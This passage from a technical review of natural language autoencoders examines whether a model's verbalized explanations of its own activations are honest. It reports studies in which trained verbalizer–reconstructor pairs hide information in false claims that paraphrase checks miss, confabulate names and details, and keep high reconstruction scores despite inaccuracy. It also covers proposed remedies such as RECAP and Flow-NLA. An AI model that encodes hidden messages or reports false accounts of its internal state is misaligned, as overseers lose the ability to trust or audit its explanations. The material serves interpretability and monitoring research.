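|---|---|---|
| What the first model writes | Answers to questions about the world | A free description of an activation |
| What the reconstructor has to recover | The predictor's latent state | One activation from one layer |
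| Strength of the reconstructor | Preferably limited | Close to that of the verbalizer |
| What ties words to their meanings | Answers labelled by people | Summaries by Claude and a penalty for drift |

A verbalizer describes activations freely, so it can mention the thief behind the screen even if nobody asked about thieves. Such a mention is better evidence than a "yes" to a direct question, because the question suggests an answer that a model could guess. But no one can require the verbalizer to address the diamond, and training rewards it for describing whatever most reduces the reconstruction error. If naming the last word of the passage cuts the squared error by 0.1 and mentioning the thief cuts it by 0.01, a verbalizer with room for only one will name the word.

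Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so a passage of 300 tokens produces 10,800 activations, and an ordinary NLA describes one of them. The description may therefore miss facts that the target stores in the others. Bazzani and Mossing gave their verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a learned average of those at earlier tokens. The reconstructor still had to recover only the activation at layer 24, because they found no benefit in reconstructing more. They point out that the verbalizer may leave out useful information from the other layers and tokens if it does not help to reconstruct that activation.

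**A strong reconstructor.** The Alignment Research Center thought the contest entries that used a reconstructor were most plausible when the reconstructor had limited computing power. The NLA's reconstructor, however, is a large part of the target itself. *NLA Models*, kitft's listing on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a 19-billion-parameter reconstructor and a 27-billion-parameter verbalizer for Gemma-3-27B, and a 47-billion-parameter reconstructor and a 71-billion-parameter verbalizer for Llama-3.3-70B. Such a reconstructor is well suited to interpreting honest descriptions because it shares the target's concepts from the start. It could also rerun the predictor from a description of its inputs, which is the loophole that worried the breaker. The cap on length narrows this loophole, but the result with 12 tokens suggests that even a short quotation would help the reconstructor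 a lot.

The NLA's loss has no term for labelled answers. In the 2022 loss, people's labels determined what the reporter's words meant in scenes that people understood, and did so throughout training. In the NLA, Claude's summaries set the meanings at the start, and after that the penalty only keeps the verbalizer's writing close to how it began.

Bazzani and Mossing restored something like the label term for the last 50 steps of training. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the passage and four continuations that the target might have written, then gave each description an accuracy score s from 1 to 9. The verbalizer's reward then included an added term, β(s − 5)/4, with the weight β making this term account for about half of the reward's variation. Like the people labelling the SmartVault's footage, the judge could check only what it was shown, which here was text, and it was told to ignore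 claims about the target's inner state.

The data also differ. The 2022 reward can separate an honest reporter from a human simulator only in scenes with hidden tampering. The Claude NLAs were trained on activations, about 95% of them from ordinary text, in which nothing is hidden from a reader. On such text, honest description earns extra reward only to the extent that the target represents something a reader would not infer from the passage.

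### Training a verbalizer to answer questions

Unlike a verbalizer, a reporter has to answer people's questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to building a reporter when they fine-tuned four training checkpoints of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?"

The fine-tuning used the same kind of examples as activation oracles, where the correct answer is known from an instruction in the conversation. In one example, a user tells the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply, then asks whether there is an idea it would like to discuss. The model receives an activation from this exchange, without the text, and must say how the assistant engages the user. The correct answer mentions the paradox.

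The researchers compared the fine-tuned verbalizers with two alternatives. One was Opus 4.6 with the same fine-tuning but no earlier training in reading activations. The other was first trained on between 16,000 and 3 million examples to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text before an activation. They then tested all the models on questions unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

Every version that started from a verbalizer did better than the one with no practice. More reconstruction training did not reliably help, though, and the version with only the warm start sometimes beat the later ones. The models that had practised reproducing text were often about as good, and they were simpler and took less compute to train. But on a test about hints in a model's reasoning, the two of them with the most practice ignored the question and tried to recite the preceding text.

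The answers were unreliable regardless of how the model had started. Rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one model produced a made-up explanation about making brand names memorable. The researchers found such fabrications harder to interpret than those in free descriptions, because the question gives the model material for a plausible story.

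These results support the modest claim that practice at putting activations into words helps a model answer questions about them. They are weak evidence for the reconstruction reward, because the warm start and the text-reproducing models did so well without it. The fine-tuning stage also had no reconstructor, so during that stage the only pressure on the answers came from questions whose answers the trainers knew. A direct translator and a human simulator score the same on such questions. The 2022 loss would have applied this pressure and the pressure to reconstruct at the same time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, with question-answering examples mixed into the reconstruction training.

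## Tests for hidden codes in trained explanations

Image translation provides an early case of a hidden code that nobody designed. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained two networks on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, one to turn photographs into maps and the other to turn maps into photographs. Training rewarded realistic pictures and also required the networks to recover each photograph after turning it into a map. A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, yet the second network restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked plain grey.

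The first network had stored the missing detail in variations too faint to see. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. As training went on, ever smaller changes to a map could make the second network produce a chosen photograph, which suggests that both networks had adapted to the code. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the maps a spare channel for the missing detail, much like Cunningham's later "free bits".

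A verbalizer could hide information in its phrasing in the same way. Researchers can test for this by changing the phrasing and measuring the reconstruction again.

### Rewording the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote explanations from different stages of NLA training and gave the new versions to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their bullet points and translating them into French caused only small drops in FVE. The drops did not grow over training, whereas they should have grown if the verbalizer had been gradually encoding more information in its wording.

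Two other rewrites, compressing the explanation to two or three sentences and removing claims that contradicted each other, lowered FVE substantially, perhaps more so late in training. The researchers expected these losses because both rewrites remove information, and didn't consider them clear evidence of a code. That explains the summaries well, but the other result is harder to interpret. Contradictory claims can't all be true, yet removing them made the reconstruction worse, which could happen if some of the false claims carried information.

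Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran similar tests on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The reconstruction score in these tests is

r(t) = [cos(R(t), h) − c₀] / (1 − c₀),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, and c₀ is the average similarity to an unrelated activation. A score of 0 is therefore chance, and 1 is perfect.

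| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the general meaning rather than the exact wording. The table is evidence against a code that depends on the choice between synonyms. It is weaker evidence against a code made of false names and places, because these are also content words, and masking them would destroy the code along with the honest information.

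In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) found that rewording explanations usually did not seriously damage the reconstructions, contrary to expectation. In 60 conversations, another language model reworded the explanations while keeping every claim. The median rewrite turned the reconstruction by 2.1% of the angle between it and the reconstruction for a different activation. Shuffling the words turned it by 15.2%. Denamganaï takes this as a sign that any private convention concerns word order, but ordinary meaning also depends on word order, so the shuffled text may just have been harder to understand.

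The reconstruction still depended somewhat on the verbalizer's own word choices. About 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of that angle, although a judge had accepted them as having the same meaning. Rewrites by the outside model also did slightly more damage than substitutions from the verbalizer's own list of likely words when both changed the same amount of text. The difference was 0.073 on the same scale (p = 0.041), which is weak evidence from a small sample.

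These results describe NLAs whose training began from readable summaries, unlike the early Anthropic runs that became garbled.

### Codes made of false claims

Paraphrasing an explanation can miss a hidden code because it preserves the explanation's claims, including the false ones. For example, a verbalizer might write "market" whenever a certain activation is high, whatever the passage is about. The reconstructor could still recover the activation if a paraphrase changed the word to "bazaar" or a French translation changed it to "marché". A test for this kind of code has to change what the explanation claims.

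Dingeto does this by replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative and leaving the rest of the text alone. The **grounding** of a claim c is the resulting fall in the reconstruction score:

G(c) = r(t) − r(t with c flipped).

A claim counts as grounded if the fall exceeds a threshold, such as 0.05. Grounding shows only that the reconstructor relies on the claim. Checking whether the claim is true helps show whether the reconstructor relies on its ordinary meaning. If a claim is grounded but false, its wording still carries information.

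The comparison requires knowing the facts for certain, so Dingeto built a synthetic setting. Dingeto trained a small language model from scratch on 120,000 stories, each made by filling five blanks in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto recorded the model's activation after the first three facts and before the other two, so it could not contain the activity or the ending. The verbalizer stated all five facts anyway, because it had learned from descriptions of whole stories.

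In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation reconstructed the activation with a score of 0.94:

| Fact | In the story | In the explanation | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | Forest | Market | 0.10 |
| Object | Compass | Mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | Juggle | Paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | Bead | Shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction relied on three false claims and hardly at all on the one true claim. It relied most on "paint", which described an event that the model had not yet read about. The activation held no information about the activity, so the pair was using that blank to store something else rather than trying and failing to report the activity. With eight possible activities and eight possible endings, the last two blanks can store log₂ 64 = 6 bits that an honest verbalizer doesn't need. These blanks are much like the craters on the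 dark side of the moon in the 2022 argument.

Codes of this kind appeared in all five standard training runs, three with these stories and two with stories set in a marketplace. For the facts that carried a code, the share of claims that were grounded was 0.30 to 0.80 higher than the share that were true. A gap of 0.60 could mean that 80% of the claims about the place affected the reconstruction but only 20% were true. The average reconstruction scores in these runs were 0.71 to 0.86, so the scores did not reveal the codes.

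A false claim can also be grounded without carrying a code. "Wood" would be wrong for a story set in a park, but it would still tell any reader that there were trees. Dingeto checked for this by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. On the facts that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims remained grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to a weaker reconstructor. Another independent reconstructor, trained on descriptions that phrased and ordered the facts differently, gave nearly the same results.

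The codes also filled blanks for which the activation contained the correct answer. In the marketplace stories, a simple classifier could read some facts from the activation correctly 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer's explanations gave them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. Reconstruction training did not make the explanations accurate, even though the correct facts were often available.

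### How far this supports the 2022 counterexample

The results of the paraphrase tests and the synthetic experiment are compatible. The paraphrase tests showed little information hidden in the wording. But paraphrasing leaves false content intact, and the synthetic experiment showed information hidden there in every standard run. An NLA could therefore pass all of Anthropic's meaning-preserving tests and still use its false claims as a code.

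The synthetic codes resemble both the simple codes in the 2022 argument, which consist of arbitrary answers, and the harder one, which consists of believable false worlds. Their false answers are arbitrary but still form a believable story, since a girl at a market with a mirror is as plausible as a girl in a forest with a compass.

The story is believable because the template chooses each fact independently, so every combination is consistent. The pair never had to search for a consistent story, so the experiment doesn't test the harder counterexample's assumption that such a search is feasible. It does show that ordinary training can find a code when false claims are free to vary, even if no one rewards deception, and it gives no sign that the code needs a large model. It is still unknown whether training would find a code when the facts tightly constrain each other. Descriptions of ordinary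 text probably fall between these two cases, since a made-up quotation or date often conflicts with nothing else in the description.

### Looking for the same codes in released NLAs

On the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, Dingeto flipped 1,517 specific claims, one at a time. Only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. One would expect higher rates if single false details carried large parts of the message, as they did in the synthetic stories.

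The true rate of grounding is probably higher than measured. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, the reconstruction score detected it only 28% of the time. Flipping one claim may also change the score little when other sentences suggest the same thing, and a code spread across many claims would be just as hard to detect. An earlier judge made valid edits only 68% of the time and often rewrote too much, which made grounding look about seven times as common. The judge used for the final figures made valid edits 99% of the time.

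The Qwen explanations also seem to fail for a different reason from the synthetic ones. After correction for chance, simple classifiers recovered specific facts from a Qwen activation only about 6% of the time, and the general subject about 18% of the time. Many of the missing details were apparently not in the activation, at least in a form such classifiers can read. In the synthetic stories, some facts were readable, but the verbalizer wrote something else.

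Denamganaï tried swapping reconstructors on released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts and up to eight altered versions of each, with one or two claims changed. A reconstructor then turned the NLA's explanation and all the accounts into activations, and Denamganaï measured how often the true account's activation was closer to the explanation's than those of the altered versions were. The results are gains, where 0% means the right explanation helped no more than one from another conversation and 100% means a perfect ranking.

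With Qwen's explanations, Qwen's reconstructor gained 17.8% and Gemma's gained 18.1%, so training together gave the Qwen pair no advantage. With Gemma's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12.2 percentage points more than Qwen's, which suggests the Gemma pair shares some conventions. But when the true accounts were reworded, Gemma's reconstructor did 18 points worse than Qwen's, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. The evidence for a private convention in the Gemma pair is therefore mixed. Neither swap could reveal a convention common to both NLAs.

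Audrey Anurin's comparison of released NLAs, which Denamganaï summarises, found a larger effect. One model's reconstructor could still use another model's explanations, but the swap reduced accuracy by an amount equal to roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Private conventions could account for some of this loss, but so could differences between the models, since a reconstructor for one model has to infer details that matter only to the other.

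### Changing the reader's training

An independent reconstructor worked well as a test in the synthetic stories, where the known facts supply accurate descriptions to train it on. For a real predictor, we lack accurate descriptions of the latent state. Using the independent reconstructor as a source of reward is also difficult. It can learn the verbalizer's code if it keeps training, as Cunningham conceded in 2022, and if it stays fixed, the verbalizer can search for text that happens to produce the right activation. Chu and colleagues found something similar in images: a faint signal added to almost any map made their second network produce whatever photograph they chose. That network had become more susceptible by training alongside the first, so an independent one might be harder to exploit.

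Developers could also paraphrase explanations during training, using a language model from another family as Cunningham's rewriting model. The Qwen results suggest that this would lower the score only modestly at first, since a paraphrase reduced it from 0.84 to 0.75 even though the reconstructor had not trained on paraphrases. However, a paraphrase of "market" would still refer to a market, so a code that depends on the claim rather than the wording would survive. Blocking codes in wording might encourage codes in claims, because the penalty for drifting from the warm start is no higher for codes in claims. Developers would also lose the paraphrase test as an independent check, because training would have selected explanations that pass it.

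Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded clauses, once by training it on its own best samples and once by reinforcement learning. The rewarded score rose both times, but the separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. At the threshold of 0.05, the share of grounded claims was 2.1% before training, 2.5% after the first method and 2.0% after the second. The verbalizer had raised its score by merging and rearranging its clauses. Even a reward that did increase the share of grounded claims would not necessarily favour honesty, because the false claims that make up a code are grounded too.

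Rewarding truth would directly penalise such claims wherever someone can check them. Bazzani and Mossing did this with their judge, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. They first applied the reward throughout training, but the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they limited it to the end. Their experiments measured accuracy and usefulness for auditing, but did not test for hidden codes.

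When Dingeto used a judge to pick the most truthful of five sampled explanations, the share of false claims fell only slightly, from about 75% to 69%.

### Training the predictor to keep facts readable

The remaining remedy changes the target model instead of the models that read it. Dingeto first trained the target to move its activations closer to their own reconstructions. At every strength tested, this removed facts that classifiers had been able to read, because the training penalized any information that the reconstruction left out. The model still predicted text as well as before, so tests of its ordinary performance would not have revealed the problem.

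The alternative is **RECAP** (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). Developers choose some facts in advance and attach simple linear predictors to one layer of the target model. The model then trains on

Loss = L<sub>text</sub> + w L<sub>facts</sub>,

where L<sub>text</sub> is the usual loss for predicting text, L<sub>facts</sub> measures how badly the linear predictors guess the chosen facts, and w sets how much the second term counts. The model has to store those facts in a form that a simple calculation can read. Developers can afterwards train a new verbalizer and reconstructor in the normal way.

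In the synthetic stories this worked almost perfectly. New classifiers read the chosen facts with 100% accuracy in all five runs, and new verbalizers stated them correctly nearly every time. The text loss rose by only 0.001 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For the story about Mia, the new explanation named the forest and the compass, and each claim had a grounding of about 0.3. The explanation still got the ending wrong, but that claim had a grounding of 0.00, so the pair was not using it as a code. One likely reason is that honest claims had already brought the score to 0.99, so a code could add almost nothing.

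Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had appeared in the recent text. The text loss rose by 0.010 nats, which was within the margin of error. Given one case where a word was present and one where it was absent, a new classifier scored the first higher 97% to 99% of the time, up from 77% to 80% without RECAP.

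Verbalizers for Pythia improved much less than the classifiers:

| Words the verbalizer said were in the text | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| True | 6% | 44% |
| Grounded, at a threshold of 0.02 | 48% | 78% |

With RECAP, 78% of the claims were grounded and only 44% were true, so at least a third were both grounded and false, compared with at least 42% without RECAP. RECAP made the explanations far more truthful, but it did not remove the pattern that had revealed codes in the synthetic stories. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for truth did not close the gap between what the classifier could read and what the verbalizer wrote.

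For this reason, Dingeto recommends checking a verbalizer's claims with a separate classifier that reads the activation. The classifier scored a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time on the RECAP version of Pythia and 82% of the time on the ordinary version. In a harder test, an adversary replaced true words in the explanation with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. The best replacements avoided about 87% of the loss in score that random false words caused. The classifier ranked true claims above these false ones 95% of the time with RECAP and 51% of the time without it, which is no better than guessing.

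**RECAP's drawbacks depend on how many facts developers choose and how long they want to keep them readable.** With 512 words instead of 64, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which makes the model's perplexity (roughly, the effective number of words it is choosing between) about 15% to 22% higher. Once ordinary training resumed, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps, although applying the extra loss at every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP therefore has to be used throughout the predictor's training and can't be added to a finished predictor.

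RECAP also did not help with facts outside the chosen set. When the adversary lied about the next 64 most common words, the classifier did no better with RECAP than without it. In the synthetic stories, choosing even one fact prevented codes everywhere, but that result comes from a single seed and is unexplained. Choosing one fact also made the others harder to read, which did not happen in Pythia. The model may not use the facts that are kept readable, since altering the activation that held the chosen facts barely changed its behaviour.

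Choosing facts in advance brings back the problem of labeling them correctly. A program can check whether a word appeared in a text, so the labels for Pythia were always right. The owners of the SmartVault would need equally reliable labels for where the diamond is, including during thefts that the camera misses. If they relied on people watching the footage, RECAP would train the predictor to keep those people's beliefs readable, and a classifier checking the reporter's answers would confirm that the diamond was safe even after a theft the camera missed.

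## False claims in explanations that reconstruct well

A verbalizer can make false claims without using a private code. A **confabulation** is a claim that the source text contradicts or does not support, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many of them in their NLAs. For example, the verbalizer wrote that a text about Korean historical records cited the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text didn't mention that source, but anyone who read the claim would correctly guess that the text was about Korean history, and the reconstructor can make the same inference.

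### How a false detail can reduce the error

Suppose an activation combines three perpendicular directions of length 1. One stands for Korean history, one for kings of the Joseon dynasty, and one for King Jungjong. Their weights are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which gives the activation a length of 1. The reconstructor takes every word in its ordinary sense and also outputs an activation of length 1.

| Description | True of the text? | Squared error |
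|---|---|---|
| It mentions King Jungjong of Joseon | Yes | 0 |
| It mentions a king of Joseon | Yes | 0.11 |
| It mentions King Sejong of Joseon | No | 0.22 |
| It is about Korean history | Yes | 0.67 |
| It is a recipe for bread | No | 2 |

Naming the wrong king, Sejong, gives a much smaller error than the true but vague description about Korean history, because the name also conveys the dynasty and that the text is about a king. "A king of Joseon" gives an even smaller error, so the loss does not favour false details as such. But training only compares the descriptions that the verbalizer samples. If it samples only the ones about Sejong and Korean history, training makes the false one more likely.

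### Which claims are more often true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these errors by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims, judged whether the text supported each one, and rated how specific it was. Haiku was generally reliable but sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner report that 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

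Claims that recurred across tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers tested this by running the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counting how often each claim made at the final token had also appeared at the earlier ones. Anthropic's researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several tokens. This helps only with errors that vary from token to token. If the verbalizer produces the same false claim whenever a certain topic comes up, that claim will recur too.

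They also deleted claims one at a time and remeasured the reconstruction error. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. Dingeto changed single claims in explanations from a released Qwen NLA and found that this also rarely affected the score much.

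Closeness in topic is enough to produce this order. Suppose the explanation in the example above also says that the text is about Korean history. Deleting the claim about Jungjong then raises the error from 0 to 0.67, while deleting the false claim about Sejong raises it less, from 0.22 to 0.67. Šekrst and Geld interpret Anthropic's result this way. They argue that if the score measured truth, a false claim would do equally badly whether or not it was close to the topic.

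These findings all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. They do not show how often a verbalizer is right about what the model is planning or believes.

### Whether training makes explanations less accurate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. It might have been expected to fall if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. They took the flat rate as a sign that the reconstruction reward probably does not directly encourage confabulation.

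Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three separate judges:

- **The utility judge** sees only the explanation and a question. It has to identify properties of the source text, pick the true continuation from ten candidates, or predict whether the target model answered, refused or asked for clarification.
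- **The source-support judge** sees the explanation and the source text. It splits the explanation into claims and labels each one supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- **The writing judge** sees only the explanation and counts unclear wording, contradictions and needless repetition.

In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, most claims failed the source-support test, although the explanations were very useful for picking the right continuation:

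| Target model | Correct continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation's tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

One source text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen verbalizer gave three names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they show that the passage is about somebody's real name, and two of the surnames end much like "Grizzell".

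An "unsupported" claim can be true. The judge accepts reasonable inferences from the text, but a model might infer something the text does not establish, such as the author's age, and an accurate report of that inference would count as unsupported. In the SmartVault, a judge checking a report against the footage would likewise mark "a thief is behind the screen" as unsupported. The judge also skips predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation, so these percentages exclude errors in both.

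Lek and colleagues then trained new NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and followed them with an index:

I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

After t training steps, R(t) is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, and D(t) is the number of writing defects per explanation. The index is 1 at the end of the warm start. FVE and the index rose together during training, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

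The index can rise a lot even if accuracy hardly changes. If the share of bad claims went from 70% to 77% and writing defects went from 0.5 to 1.4 per explanation, the two ratios would be 1.1 and 2.8, and the index would be 1.95. Nearly all of the increase would come from the writing defects. Two quantities that both rise during training will also be correlated even if neither causes the other. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction has to come with more confabulation.

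Part of the apparent conflict with Anthropic's result disappears once the index is split up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily. The remaining disagreement is about accuracy:

| | Target models | What the researchers counted | Change during reconstruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude models | Claims about the text that are verifiably false | Roughly flat |
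| Lek and colleagues | Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters | Claims about the text that are contradicted or unsupported | Increased |
| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | Plausible claims, with partial credit | Fell from 21% to 7.6% |

The studies differ in their models, data and definitions, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. Verbalizers may simply be more accurate when the target model is larger. None of the three found that reconstruction training by itself made explanations more accurate overall.

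The explanations did become more specific to their source texts. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability the judge gave to the correct answer after reading the text's own explanation with its probability after reading the other text's explanation. The logarithm of the ratio rose from about 0.6–1.1 nats to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates. Most of this increase came from the other text's explanation misleading the judge more, and a smaller part came from the text's own explanation helping it more.

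### Starting from false explanations

Zhang and Turner tested how much the accuracy of an NLA depends on its warm start. They trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. For a second, they told Claude to work out what the model was likely thinking about and then write something related but entirely false. For example, Claude wrote that the craft in an advertisement about Latin American textile art came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

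| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reconstruction training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reconstruction training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false warm start gave the second NLA a much lower FVE than the first, but reconstruction training removed nearly all of that difference without making its explanations much truer. An auditor who looked only at the final FVE would miss that one NLA made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other.

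Training did remove text that was useless for reconstruction. In another experiment, Claude ended every description with a sentence saying Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to copy the sentence in the warm start, then dropped it completely within 100 training steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, 9% of explanations still mentioned the city after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions had a 150-token limit, and words that are the same for every activation use up that space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so training may keep it.

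Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why mostly false explanations reconstruct so well. First, the few true parts account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude was told to make everything up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and earlier research had found that the paragraph about the last token matters far more than the other two. An NLA that learned to write only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims vary with the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. They may be close to the right theme, or work more like the codes in Dingeto's synthetic stories.

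The experiment used one small model and only 20,000 documents. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was more accurate despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so FVE is a poor guide to accuracy across these systems as well.

### Information that squared error does not reward

Reconstruction can also give no credit for true information. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, each with length 1:

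(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1).

The reconstructor has to output one estimate u, also of length 1. If μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation, the expected error is

E‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2 u·μ,

where H is the activation. The best choice is to point u in the same direction as μ, which gives an error of 2 − 2‖μ‖.

Without an explanation, the four directions cancel out, so μ is zero and the error is 2. The explanation "it is horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities, which is 1 bit of information. But right and left also cancel out, so μ is still zero, the error is still 2, and the explanation gets no credit.

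The explanation "it points right or up" also conveys 1 bit, but the average of these two directions is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71. This reduces the error to 2 − 1.41 = 0.59. Two equally informative explanations can therefore earn very different rewards, depending on whether the remaining possibilities lie close together.

The inequality from the 2022 proposal still holds here. A reconstructor that gives a single estimate amounts to a model q that spreads probability around one direction. Such a model cannot represent "either right or left, but nothing in between", so its lower bound on the information is far too low.

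This blind spot could affect language if, for example, strongly positive and strongly negative reviews pointed in opposite directions. Saying that a review was strongly worded, without saying whether it was positive or negative, would then receive little reward. Lek and colleagues do not measure how often real explanations have this problem. The example shows only that a true statement can receive little reward, and does not by itself explain why verbalizers make false ones.

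### Rewarding the whole distribution

**Flow-NLA**, the method that Lek and colleagues propose, replaces the single estimate with a model of all the activations that fit an explanation. The verbalizer works as before. The reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation,

x = aH + bε,

where ε is random Gaussian noise and a² + b² = 1. It has to work out what the noise was, which is equivalent to estimating the original activation. A good explanation makes this easier by ruling out activations that the noisy copy leaves possible.

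In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation is (1, 0), b is 0.6 times a, and the noisy copy is a × (0.55, 0.5), which is almost as close to "up" as to "right". Without an explanation, the best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out "up", so the best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0), with a squared error of less than 0.01.

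The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise:

Reward = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, with λ = log(a²/b²) running from −8 to 8.

Here ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. Low λ means mostly noise and high λ means mostly signal. For a given activation, this reward is a lower bound on the log probability of the activation given the explanation, apart from a term that does not depend on the explanation. In the example, the reward for "horizontal" is about log 2 nats (1 bit) higher than the reward for an uninformative explanation, which matches the 1 bit of information that "horizontal" conveys.

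Intermediate noise levels are the most useful, because with almost no noise the copy reveals the activation and the explanation hardly matters, while with almost pure noise the task becomes ordinary reconstruction again. The reconstructor also has to adapt as the verbalizer's use of words changes, so Lek and colleagues score explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's recent versions.

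Flow-NLA kept most of the usefulness of ordinary NLAs and made fewer unsupported claims:

| Target model | Method | Text properties identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
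| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

With Flow-NLA's explanations, the judge predicted the target model's behaviour slightly less well for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma. Late in training, the share of bad claims was close to or below its level after the warm start. Flow-NLA therefore mostly prevented explanations from getting worse, but 61% to 73% of its claims still failed the test.

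The new reward may not have caused the improvement, because the two methods also differ in how the reconstructor starts out and in their use of a running average. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how they ran the models limit what they can conclude about the cause.

The new reward doesn't require explanations to be true either. Suppose the verbalizer writes "right" for every horizontal activation, including those that point left. The reconstructor will learn to treat "right" as "right or left", and the false statement will then get the same reward as the accurate "horizontal".

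### Rewarding recovery of the source text

Another way to reduce confabulation is to compare the output with the source text during training. Bazzani and Mossing did this by rewarding factual claims near the end of training, but their NLA then became less sensitive to concepts they had artificially added to the activations. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) made recovery of the text the whole objective.

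The AVPO method first trains a model, called an inverter, to reproduce a text of up to 64 tokens from the activation at its last token. The inverter then writes eight versions of each text and is trained to prefer those that score higher. A version scores well if it contains the same names and numbers as the original and if another model can use it to answer one question about the original's gist and one about a detail. To answer a user's question, a separate model reads only the text the inverter recovered. Anyone can therefore inspect that text to see whether a wrong answer came from a bad recovery or from a mistake in answering.

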